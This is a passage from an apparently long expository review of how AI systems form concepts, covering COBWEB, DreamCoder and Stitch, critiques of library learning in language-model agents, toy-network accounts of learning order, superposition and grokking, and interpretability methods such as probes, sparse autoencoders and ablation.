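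*Knowledge Acquisition via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) introduced COBWEB, which uses category utility to build a tree of classes without labels. It takes in objects one at a time. For each class it stores only a table of how often each attribute value has occurred, so it can compute scores without going back to earlier objects.

When a new object arrives, COBWEB starts at the top of the tree and compares four moves. It can place the object in the existing class that suits it best, or make a new class for it. It can merge the two best-suited classes into one and put the object there. Or it can split the best-suited class by removing it and moving its subclasses up a level. COBWEB makes whichever move gives the highest average score, then repeats the comparison one level down.

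Suppose COBWEB already has the two clean classes from the example and the fifth object is (1,0). Placing this object in either class gives a score of about 0.35, and making a new class gives 0.32. Merging the two classes gives 0, since everything is then in one class, and splitting a class scores lower than placing the object. COBWEB therefore puts the object in an existing class. If the fifth object is instead (2,2), which has a new value on both attributes, a new class scores 0.43 and an existing one 0.37, so COBWEB makes a new concept.

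The object (1,0) fits both classes equally well. Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024) explain in *Cobweb* that the program breaks such ties at random, so two runs over the same objects can end with different concepts. The order in which the program sees the objects can also change the result. Merging and splitting reduce the effect of order because they let COBWEB undo a grouping it made after seeing only a few objects.

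Unlike most networks, COBWEB can also keep learning while it is in use. Each new object revises some concepts by changing their counts, and splitting a concept removes it from the tree. When a user only wants a prediction, COBWEB sorts an incomplete object down the tree without changing the tree, then fills in the missing attributes from one of the classes the object passes through.

The sort of concept COBWEB appears to have depends on which class it reads its answers from. Lian and colleagues compared the program with people who had learned to sort simple geometric figures into two categories. When it read its answers from the bottom of the tree, which stores individual cases, its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.77. When it read them from the class with the highest category utility, which is closer to an average, the correlation was 0.71. The same tree can therefore supply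 something like Machery's exemplars or his prototypes, although in this experiment the two methods differed little on the figures that best separate exemplar theory from prototype theory.

### Recent successors

Much of the later work on COBWEB concerns catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that learns new categories often loses older ones, because both depend on the same weights. COBWEB is less prone to this, since a new object changes only the counts along its own path through the tree. *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) extended the method to images, and *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) examined why it resists forgetting. According to Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, the image version kept its old categories without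 rehearsing stored examples, and the 2025 study traced this to how COBWEB updates its concepts, which does not involve the gradual weight changes used to train networks.

Other versions of COBWEB handle language. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (2024) used COBWEB to guess a hidden word from the words around it. *CobwebTM* (2026) sorts documents into a hierarchy of topics, using as attributes the numbers that a trained language model assigns to each document. It still forms groups by COBWEB's rule, but nobody chose these attributes one by one, because the language model learned them in training.

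Wang and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that image generators known as diffusion models implicitly form concepts in the way COBWEB does. These models learn to remove noise from pictures. At low noise levels, the pictures with the highest probability under the model are close to individual training examples. At higher levels, these peaks of probability merge into broader types, and tracing the mergers gives a tree. On two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the trees were consistent with COBWEB's, as was the level at which the most useful categories appeared. This suggests that a system with no explicit rule for scoring concepts can arrive at similar groupings. However, both collections are simple and fall into ten clear classes, so many methods would probably find similar groups in them.

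### Description length

A concept can also be useful because it makes other things shorter to describe. When a set of programs uses a library of reusable routines, its description length is the number of symbols needed to write the library plus the number needed to write the programs with it. A rule based on description length adds a routine to the library only if doing so lowers this total.

Suppose a fragment of code has 10 symbols and occurs k times. Writing it out in full each time takes 10k symbols. Storing it in a library takes 10 symbols, plus one symbol for its name at each use, for a total of 10 + k. If the fragment occurs once, storing it raises the total from 10 to 11. If it occurs twice, storing it lowers the total from 20 to 12, so it is worth keeping only if it occurs at least twice. Shorter fragments can need more uses. Storing a 2-symbol fragment makes no difference to the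 total at two uses and lowers it only from the third.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that applies this rule to its own programs. It receives a set of tasks, such as examples of number lists before and after some operation, and has to write a program that performs each operation. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, using its present library. A neural network suggests which routines are likely to help.
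2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments that they share, and adds those that most reduce the total length of library plus programs. It stops when no addition would reduce the total.
3. In the dreaming phase, it retrains the neural network on solutions it has found and on random programs built from the new library. The next search can then make use of the new routines.

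Ellis and colleagues treat a program's length as a measure of how improbable it is, so the library with the smallest total length is also the most probable given the tasks. DreamCoder minimises −log P(L) − Σ log P(x | ρ)P(ρ | L), where L is the library, the sum runs over the tasks x, and ρ is the best rewriting of each task's solution.

The rewriting matters because programs can share an idea without sharing any text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another adds one to every number, and each spells out how to go through the list. It takes some rearrangement to see that both apply a function to every element. Programmers call this routine "map", and DreamCoder discovered it from a small set of basic operations. In that case, DreamCoder represented all of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in a structure with about a million nodes, which it could compute in minutes.

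A new routine also affects how hard it is to find later solutions. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of the search is roughly the number of plausible routines at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With 10 routines and a program of 6 steps, there are a million possibilities. Adding an eleventh routine cuts this to 14,641 if it shortens the program to 4 steps, but raises it to about 1.8 million if the program stays the same length. A needless concept therefore makes the search harder as well as taking up space. DreamCoder's neural network helps limit this added difficulty by ruling out unlikely routines.

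DreamCoder worked through 109 tasks on number lists and built a library of around 20 routines. One of them returns the nth largest number in a list and relies on routines learned earlier, including one that finds the maximum. With this library, DreamCoder could sort a list by finding the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It found this sorting program, which has five function calls, in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

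DreamCoder also rediscovered parts of vector algebra and physics, including Newton's and Coulomb's laws. This was good evidence that compression can recover a useful vocabulary when the tasks share structure. It was not scientific discovery in the usual sense, because people already knew these laws and the researchers supplied the problems.

### Stitch and a test on everyday events

DreamCoder's rewriting step became very slow when the programs were long or numerous. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a faster tool called Stitch, which looks for shared patterns directly. In ordinary notation, three of their example programs contain 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). The best abstraction is "3 plus the product of two things", which fits all three.

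Stitch starts with an unfinished pattern such as "3 plus something" and fills in the gaps. A more specific pattern can match only places that the earlier version matched, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save. It abandons the pattern if it has already found an abstraction that saves more. In the comparison with DreamCoder's method, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed the programs as well or better. It also handled collections of a few hundred programs that the older method could not.

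The comparison measured a library's quality by how much it compressed the programs. Stitch is thus a better way to apply the rule, but we can't tell from its success whether the rule picks concepts that are good for anything besides compression.

Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, applied the rule to everyday events. In 1972, Roger Schank proposed that all descriptions of events rest on a small set of primitive actions, such as transferring possession, moving somewhere and passing on information. Schank chose these actions by intuition, and Balogh tested whether compression would produce the same ones.

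His program represents an event as a change in a list of facts. When John gives Mary a book, "John has the book" disappears and "Mary has the book" appears. The program starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove one, move one between people, or change a value. Describing the gift with the general "move" operator takes five units, one to select the operator and one each for John, Mary, the book and the relation "has". An operator with "has" built in takes only four. Defining that operator takes five units, which are recovered by the fifth use, so over 110 such events it saves a net 105 units.

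On 500 invented events, compression produced counterparts of Schank's operators for possession, movement and information. It treated information differently from possession, because someone who passes on information still has it. The total description became 25 per cent shorter. Balogh then used 2,000 events from ATOMIC, a collection of commonsense inferences written by crowdworkers. The most common operators for these events concerned what people want, feel and are like, none of which Schank had included.

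Balogh argues that the operators reflect the structure of events in general, partly because a library learned from one collection works on another. His figures give this limited support. Describing an event in ATOMIC takes 35.7 bits with the four starting operators and 35.0 with the library learned there, a saving of 2 per cent. A library learned from GLUCOSE, a collection of short stories, also takes 35.7 bits on ATOMIC, so it is no better than the starting operators. Some of the benefit carries over in the other direction. Describing an event in the stories takes 33.6 bits with the starting operators, 33.1 with the ATOMIC library and 32.2 with the stories' own library.

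The relations also came from Balogh, who converted each ATOMIC entry about what someone wants into a fact with the relation "wants". Compression then selected "wants" to be an operator because it was common enough, but people had prepared the list of candidates.

### Whether systems reuse what they learn

Compression rewards routines for past use, but a library is meant to help with future problems. After DreamCoder, several researchers asked language models to write and store reusable routines, and reported that this improved accuracy. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two of these systems reused their routines.

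LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and stores lemmas, which are small results it can use in later proofs. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published records of its successful attempts, only 1,233 of them were available to it when it wrote the final proof. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for lemmas by name, in case the system had altered the text, and again found none in more than two solutions. They then gave each problem its own separate store, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

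TroVE writes short Python programs to answer competition mathematics questions and stores helper functions. Across 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions. It reused two of them in correct solutions, three times in total. One recognises perfect squares and the other recognises primes. Without its library but with the same number of attempts, TroVE was more accurate in three of the four subjects tested.

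Later work supported these findings and offered a simpler explanation for the reported gains. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested whether LEGO-Prover might be adapting its lemmas instead of copying them. They measured how much of a lemma one would have to change to find it in a finished proof. Retrieved lemmas resembled the proof at hand more than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble two different proofs. The system therefore seemed to be using each lemma for only one problem.

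They also found that an attempt by LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler system without a library, and about fourteen times as much with one model. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29 per cent and the simpler system 23 per cent when both had the same number of attempts. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved 24 per cent. With a cheaper model on the full test, it solved 17.5 per cent and the simpler system 35.9 per cent.

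Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, did the same for TroVE. The original report gave TroVE 20 per cent accuracy, against 12 per cent for a model without a library. Given as many attempts as TroVE, the plain model reached 24 per cent. They also corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised its accuracy to 25 per cent, but its lead over the plain model was not statistically significant. Berlot-Attwell co-wrote all three critiques, so they are not fully independent, but others can easily check the counts and the compute comparisons.

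These results are evidence against the assumption that a system that stores routines will reuse them. They are not direct evidence against selecting entries by description length, because neither LEGO-Prover nor TroVE did so. A lemma used once makes the total description longer, so a compression rule would have rejected nearly everything in LEGO-Prover's store. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend combining language models with systematic refactoring like DreamCoder's. They also acknowledge that the mathematics questions may have offered few chances for reuse, since standard Python libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common.

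But Sesterhenn and colleagues cite 2024 work by Li and Ellis (Ellis is the lead author of DreamCoder) in which simply fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it many times did significantly better than a combined system of the kind recommended. A good library may save less effort when the model using it already knows most of the routines it would contain.

The newest agents do reuse stored skills, unlike the earlier agents that were found to reuse almost none. In *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write robot programs, Anthropic's Opus model used 202 different stored skills a total of 660 times, though most of the skills in the libraries went unused. *LAGO* (2026) reports that its agents took about 79 to 86 per cent of their routines from a library, but cautions that this figure counts retrievals and does not show that the retrieved content helped.

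### What people still have to decide

Both rules need a starting vocabulary. Suppose the four objects in the first example have three more attributes. On all three, the same (1,1) object and (0,0) object share one value, and the other two objects share the other value. Grouping the objects by these new attributes scores 0.75, while the original two classes still score 0.5. Neither set of attributes is wrong, and the formula provides no basis for choosing which set to record.

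A concept's description length depends on the starting vocabulary, so "green" is shorter in one of Goodman's two vocabularies and "grue" is shorter in the other. This matters less for a concept that a system uses often, because its definition adds to the total length only once. But two rival concepts may differ in length by only a few symbols, and then the starting vocabulary can determine which one the system chooses. The starting vocabulary also affects what a limited search will find. Balogh's program ended up with a slightly better library when he gave it two starting operators instead of four, although the four included those two.

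People also choose the tasks or examples. The operator for passing on information accounted for 24 per cent of uses in Balogh's invented events and 1 per cent in ATOMIC. He built the invented events from templates such as "tell" and "teach", so the high figure reflects his choice of templates more than how often people exchange information.

Someone has to choose the measure. Bowers and colleagues say that what makes a good abstraction depends on the application, and they designed Stitch's search so that others can replace compression with a different goal. The choice matters most for rare cases. Category utility weights each class by its share of the objects. If a system has ten classes, an eleventh that covers one object in a thousand will almost never add the required 10 per cent to the total gain. A description-length rule likewise rejects a routine that a system has needed only once,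 even if that one use prevented a fire. Anyone who wants a system to keep such concepts has to make the score count the harm of lacking them.

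## How training selects concepts without anyone choosing them

COBWEB and DreamCoder apply a scoring rule to each candidate concept. Ordinary network training has no such rule, yet it still favours some concepts over others that would also fit the data. Results from very small networks, which are simple enough to work through by hand, partly explain why.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children tend to tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. Neural networks often learn in the same order, and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why for one kind of network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and is trained to predict the item's properties, such as being able to fly. It has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning its units only multiply and add. A single layer could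 compute anything this network can, but it would learn differently.

A slightly expanded version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into independent patterns. One pattern covers what all the items have in common. The others contrast animals with plants, the bird with the fish, and the tree with the flower. Each pattern has a strength, *s*, which reflects how much of the table's variation it accounts for. The animal–plant pattern is about 1.7 times as strong as the bird–fish pattern because it helps predict the properties of all four items, while the bird–fish pattern helps with only two.

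Let a(t) be how much of a pattern the network has learned by time t. If all the weights start out very small, then

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the tiny starting value and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at *s*. The slow start comes from having two layers. The algorithm changes each layer in proportion to the weights in the other, so while both are near zero, neither changes much. At any moment a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, so a stronger pattern pulls ahead of a weaker one from the same start.

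Going from a starting value of ε to within ε of *s* takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). Suppose two distinctions have strengths 4 and 1, and ε is 0.001. The stronger one takes about 2.1 units of τ, which is 30 per cent of the roughly 6.9 units the weaker one takes. This share approaches a quarter as the starting weights shrink. After 2 units, the network has learned more than 99 per cent of the stronger distinction and about 5 per cent of the weaker. A network with a single layer would learn the same fraction of both at any moment.

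Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. In the example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 once it has learned what all the items have in common, because one of the four items flies. It rises to 0.5 when the network learns to separate animals from plants, because one of the two animals flies. It falls to zero only when the network separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe worms have bones.

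With enough time and a wide enough middle layer, this network learns every pattern. The result therefore concerns the order of learning, and it affects which concepts survive only if training stops early or the middle layer is too narrow for all of them. But Saxe and colleagues also found a threshold below which a category never forms. Suppose Kₒ items out of Nₒ belong to a category, and K_f features out of N_f go with it. These features occur with probability *p* in the members, and all other combinations of item and feature occur with a lower probability *q*. The category's coherence is

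C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

and the network does not learn the category if C is 1 or less. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with the bracket equal to 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. One of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71 and disappears in the noise.

Networks learn strong patterns first, whether or not those patterns are broad. The broad patterns are strongest when the data form a simple hierarchy. But if the middle-level categories differ sharply enough from one another, they become the strongest, and a network can learn "bird" before "animal". This is an alternative to category utility as an explanation of why people prefer middle-level categories.

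### Sharing a limited number of dimensions

Räz describes the concepts in a network as competing for limited space. A horn detector helps the network recognise cows, but it takes up space that could be used to tell cats from dogs. A network can partly avoid this trade-off through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines when this happens.

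Their network receives a list of *n* numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then recover the original. It outputs x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature *i*.

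If two directions are not at right angles, activity in one feature changes the reading of the other. Without the ReLU step, this interference always adds at least as much error as storing an extra feature removes, so the network stores only the *m* most important features. With ReLU, two features can point in opposite directions. When one occurs alone, it gives the other a negative reading, which ReLU sets to zero, so errors arise only when both occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

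To find out what decides whether and how a network stores a feature, the researchers studied the case of two features and one dimension. They gave one feature an importance of 1 and varied the importance of the other, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often both features occurred, from always to one case in a hundred. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like the chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. The diagram has three regions: the network ignores the extra feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions.

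A simplified calculation without the constants b shows where the regions come from. Each feature occurs in a share *p* of cases, and the extra feature has importance *I*. Ignoring the extra feature gives an average loss of Ip/3, and ignoring the other gives p/3. Sharing the dimension gives p²(1 + I)/6, since it causes errors only when both features occur. Choosing the option with the lowest loss gives the following outcomes for the extra feature.

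| Importance of the extra feature | Features occur in 90% of cases | 30% of cases | 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ignored | ignored | shares |
| 0.5 | ignored | shares | shares |
| 2 | has the dimension to itself | shares | shares |
| 10 | has the dimension to itself | has the dimension to itself | shares |

The borders between the regions are sharp, so a slight increase in a feature's importance can take it from absent to stored at full strength.

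When a feature is rare, ignoring it adds little error, because that error is proportional to *p*, but letting it share a dimension with another rare feature adds even less, because that error is proportional to *p*². If the two features have different frequencies, *p*² becomes the product of the two. The extra feature's own frequency then cancels out of the comparison between ignoring it and letting it share, so the choice depends on how often the other feature occurs. A rare concept that category utility would rule out can therefore survive in a network if it shares a dimension with another rare one, although the network may then confuse the two. Räz mentions a unit in a real image network that responded to both cats and cars, which may have arisen this way.

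A feature's frequency largely determines whether a network stores it when something discourages features from sharing dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar toy network and added a penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. When they reversed the penalty to encourage a direction for every feature, the network stored nearly all of them.

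### Cheap solutions displace expensive ones

Researchers sometimes train small networks to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. A network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums soon gets all of those right but nearly all of the others wrong, because it has memorised the answers. If the researchers keep training it on the same sums, it may much later begin to get the others right too. This delayed success, called grokking, is puzzling because the network was already making no mistakes on the training sums.

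Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that training still had something to improve. The objective in these experiments has two parts:

L = L_error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets how heavily the objective penalises it. The first part keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, which usually requires larger weights, while the second part pushes the weights down. A circuit is an internal mechanism that produces answers, and one circuit is more efficient than another if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. If a general method of addition is more efficient than memorising, the algorithm can lower the objective by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Memorisation still dominates at the start, because the network learns it faster.

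Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are enough by simulating one general and one memorising circuit. The simulation reproduced the delayed success. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never took over. When they let both develop at the same speed, the network generalised without delay.

The number of training examples determines which circuit needs less weight and so incurs the smaller penalty. A general method can stay the same when a sum is added, but a memorising circuit has to store the new sum. Suppose, for illustration, that the general method needs 100 units of weight and that memorising needs one unit for every ten sums. With 3,000 sums, memorising needs 300 units, so the general method has the smaller penalty. With 500 sums, memorising needs only 50 units and has the smaller penalty. The critical size, at which both need the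 same weight, is 1,000 sums. Doubling the penalty per unit of weight does not change this size, because it doubles the penalty on both circuits.

Measurements by Varma and colleagues supported the idea that memorising more examples takes larger weights, though the increase need not follow a straight line. They trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. To reach a given confidence, these networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the general method did not.

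The theory also predicted a reversal that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported. They trained networks on all the sums, so that the networks had the general method, and then continued training on a smaller set. When this set was below a certain size, accuracy on the sums left out fell almost to zero. Networks often forget when they learn something new, but here the researchers had only removed examples. The general method still gave the right answer to every remaining sum, but it disappeared because a method with a smaller penalty had become good enough. As the theory predicted, the strength of the penalty made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

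When the training set is near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of the two methods. Of 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six settled at intermediate accuracy on unseen sums, including one that reached 83 per cent.

These successful predictions are strong evidence that efficiency matters in such networks. But the account is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without a penalty on weights, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm also favours the general method in some other way. They do not explain why the general method takes longer to learn.

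### Which of these pressures are utility

A concept's utility is how much it contributes to a stated purpose, minus its drawbacks. If the purpose is to lower the training objective, the pressures found in these small networks relate to utility as follows.

| Selection pressure | What it favours | Relation to utility |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to the objective | concepts whose absence causes costly errors | the benefit each time the concept applies |
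| Frequency | concepts that apply often | multiplies that benefit, but is not a benefit in itself |
| Explained variation | concepts that predict many properties of many items | the total benefit, if the objective is squared error |
| Cost in weights | concepts that need only small weights | a cost, if the objective penalises large weights |

In Saxe and colleagues' network, learning a distinction of strength *s* lowers the squared error in proportion to s², so a distinction of strength 4 lowers it sixteen times as much as one of strength 1. Interference counts against learning a feature, because a feature that shares a dimension with another makes the other less accurate.

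How quickly a network learns a concept is separate from how useful the concept is. The same two distinctions are just as useful in a network with one layer, but that network learns neither before the other. In grokking, memorisation comes first because the network learns it quickly, even when it is the less efficient solution. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between the time it takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise. If engineers stop training early, the network may have a concept because it was easy to learn and may lack a more useful one.

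Training can also produce useful concepts in larger networks. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examined NeuroSAT, a network that other researchers had trained to predict whether a logical formula has a solution. A solution makes each variable true or false so that every clause of the formula holds. A variable "supports" a clause if it is the only one that makes the clause true, so changing a variable that supports many clauses would make them all false. People had used the idea of support in their own programs, and NeuroSAT's internal activity came to track it although nobody had given it to the network.

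The concepts Shoham and colleagues identified lay mostly along two directions, which accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the network's internal state. A simpler network they trained to reproduce these concepts solved formulas equally well with 91 per cent fewer weights. They also used one of the concepts to make a classical program find solutions about 1.5 times as fast. These results show that the concepts were useful for solving formulas, but not that they formed because they were useful, since Shoham and colleagues counted something as a concept only if it helped with the task.

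Calling a solution useful also requires saying what it is useful for. When Varma and colleagues cut the number of sums in the training data, memorising served the training objective better than the general method did, but anyone who wanted the network to add would have preferred the general method.

A network's built-in biases, like Goodman's entrenchment, help select among generalisations that fit the same examples. The general method and the memorised answers agree on every training sum, just as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined so far, and the penalty on weights favours one of the two. Entrenchment, however, comes from past predictions, while the preference for small weights exists before training begins. Which concept that preference favours also depends on how engineers encode the inputs. A network whose inputs recorded "grue", "bleen" and the date might need extra weights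 to work out "green". The parallel is closer when engineers train an existing network on a new task, because the network starts with features that earlier training strengthened. But those features generally became strong because they lowered the error, whereas a concept can become entrenched without predicting well.

### How far the results carry over to language models

Of these accounts, superposition has the most direct support from large language models. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature. Language models may have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models store the tokens in overlapping directions rather than dropping the rare ones.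 As in their toy network, the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. The part of the models' error that depends on size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the 1/*m* that Liu and colleagues predicted.

Tokens are a convenient test case because engineers have a complete list of them, whereas nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that researchers therefore cannot measure superposition exactly in real models, though they can in toy ones. The lack of a list also makes the phase diagram hard to check, because that requires knowing each feature's importance and frequency. Liu and colleagues did not establish why language models share dimensions so heavily, but they suggest that how these models calculate error may contribute.

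The evidence on learning order is more mixed. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the theory to networks that predict the next word. In their version, the network again learns the strongest patterns first, this time from a table of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a small two-layer language model on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is…", completed with the name of an animal or plant. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also links how concepts are arranged to which words occur together.

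Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive the order of learning for models trained with squared error, which language models do not normally use. Their analysis also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues studied have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found meaningful groups of words in the finished GPT-2 model, but did not test the order in which it had learned them.

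Studies of larger models during training have had mixed results. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found hints that Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, learned some simpler kinds of grammatical agreement before more complex ones. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), however, features for particular tokens came first and more abstract features later. This order is evidence against a general rule that broad concepts come before narrow ones, but less clearly against the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which concepts that explain more variation are learned first. A feature for one very common word might explain more variation than an abstract feature does, but researchers would have to measure this for each feature.

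*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares learning order across several families of models with up to 13 billion weights, using copies saved roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing suits slow changes, but it would be too wide to show the order of events within the main improvement in Pythia-1B's grammar, which happened before the model had read 4 billion tokens.

Circuit efficiency is the hardest of these accounts to apply to a language model. Modular addition has two solutions, with nothing in between: a general one that is learned slowly but needs only small weights, and a memorised one that is learned quickly but needs larger weights. Predicting text takes many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in the weights they need and how quickly they are learned. Efficiency is also harder to define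 for a language model, because no single circuit gets all the training data right. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for a shift from memorising to generalising while a language model trains, but such a shift could have several causes. To show that efficiency was responsible, researchers would need to identify two circuits that do the same job, compare the size of the weights they require, and test whether changing the amount of relevant data reverses which one training favours.

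## Finding a trained network's concepts and following them through training

Researchers have to find a concept in a language model's internal activity before they can ask why it is there or whether it is any good. They use probes to test for a concept they already have in mind, sparse autoencoders to look for concepts nobody specified, and ablation to check whether the model uses the concepts they find.

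### Probes

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in Pythia-1B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that the total is, for example, positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A harder case is a text that begins "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

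A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, guard against this by testing the probe on nouns left out of its training data, so that it can't succeed by memorising words such as "keys". They also fit probes to the untrained network, to the words of the prompt alone and to random numbers. A probe on the trained network is informative only to the extent that it outperforms these. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy stayed below 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

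Probes can find information that a model's answers do not yet show. To predict the next token, a language model gives each token *v* a score h · w_v, where h is the final internal activity and w_v is a list of output weights for that token, which the model also has to learn. In one experiment, He and colleagues took the activity that Pythia-1B produced for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps. It favoured "is" when combined with the output weights from that point in training, but "are" when combined with those of the finished model.

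If we date a concept by the model's answers, we may therefore be measuring when the output weights learned to use the concept rather than when it formed. To test this, He et al. trained small models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. When those weights learned faster, the answers caught up with the probes sooner, and the final error hardly changed. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

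Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. It can also detect only concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the activity x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how active each feature is. It is usually much longer than x, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ reconstructs the activity by adding up the directions of the few active features, plus a constant. Training lowers

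L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* most active features instead of using the second term. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common.

A convincing description of a feature is not enough to show that the network learned the concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights and still got features with plausible descriptions. Those networks had learned nothing, so the features presumably reflect patterns in the text. The same could be true of some features in a trained network.

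### Ablation

Ablation means switching off an internal component to see what changes in the output. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut apply it to grammar. They measure how far a model prefers the wrong verb to the right one:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

A feature's indirect effect is m with the feature switched off, minus m with it on. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so that m is about −1.1. If switching the feature off changes both probabilities to 0.3, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. A positive effect means the feature was helping.

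Ablation provides evidence that a network uses a concept, which the other two methods do not, but the result depends on how a component is switched off. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) warns that setting a component to zero does not always remove what it represents. For example, the value along a direction might be 6 for plural subjects and 2 for singular ones. Setting it to zero would then make every subject look more singular than any real one. Zero is a more natural choice for a sparse autoencoder's features, which are zero most of the time. Researchers should still switch off random directions of the same size for comparison, because almost any damage can make a model worse.

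A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. The model may not use the feature, or another feature may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

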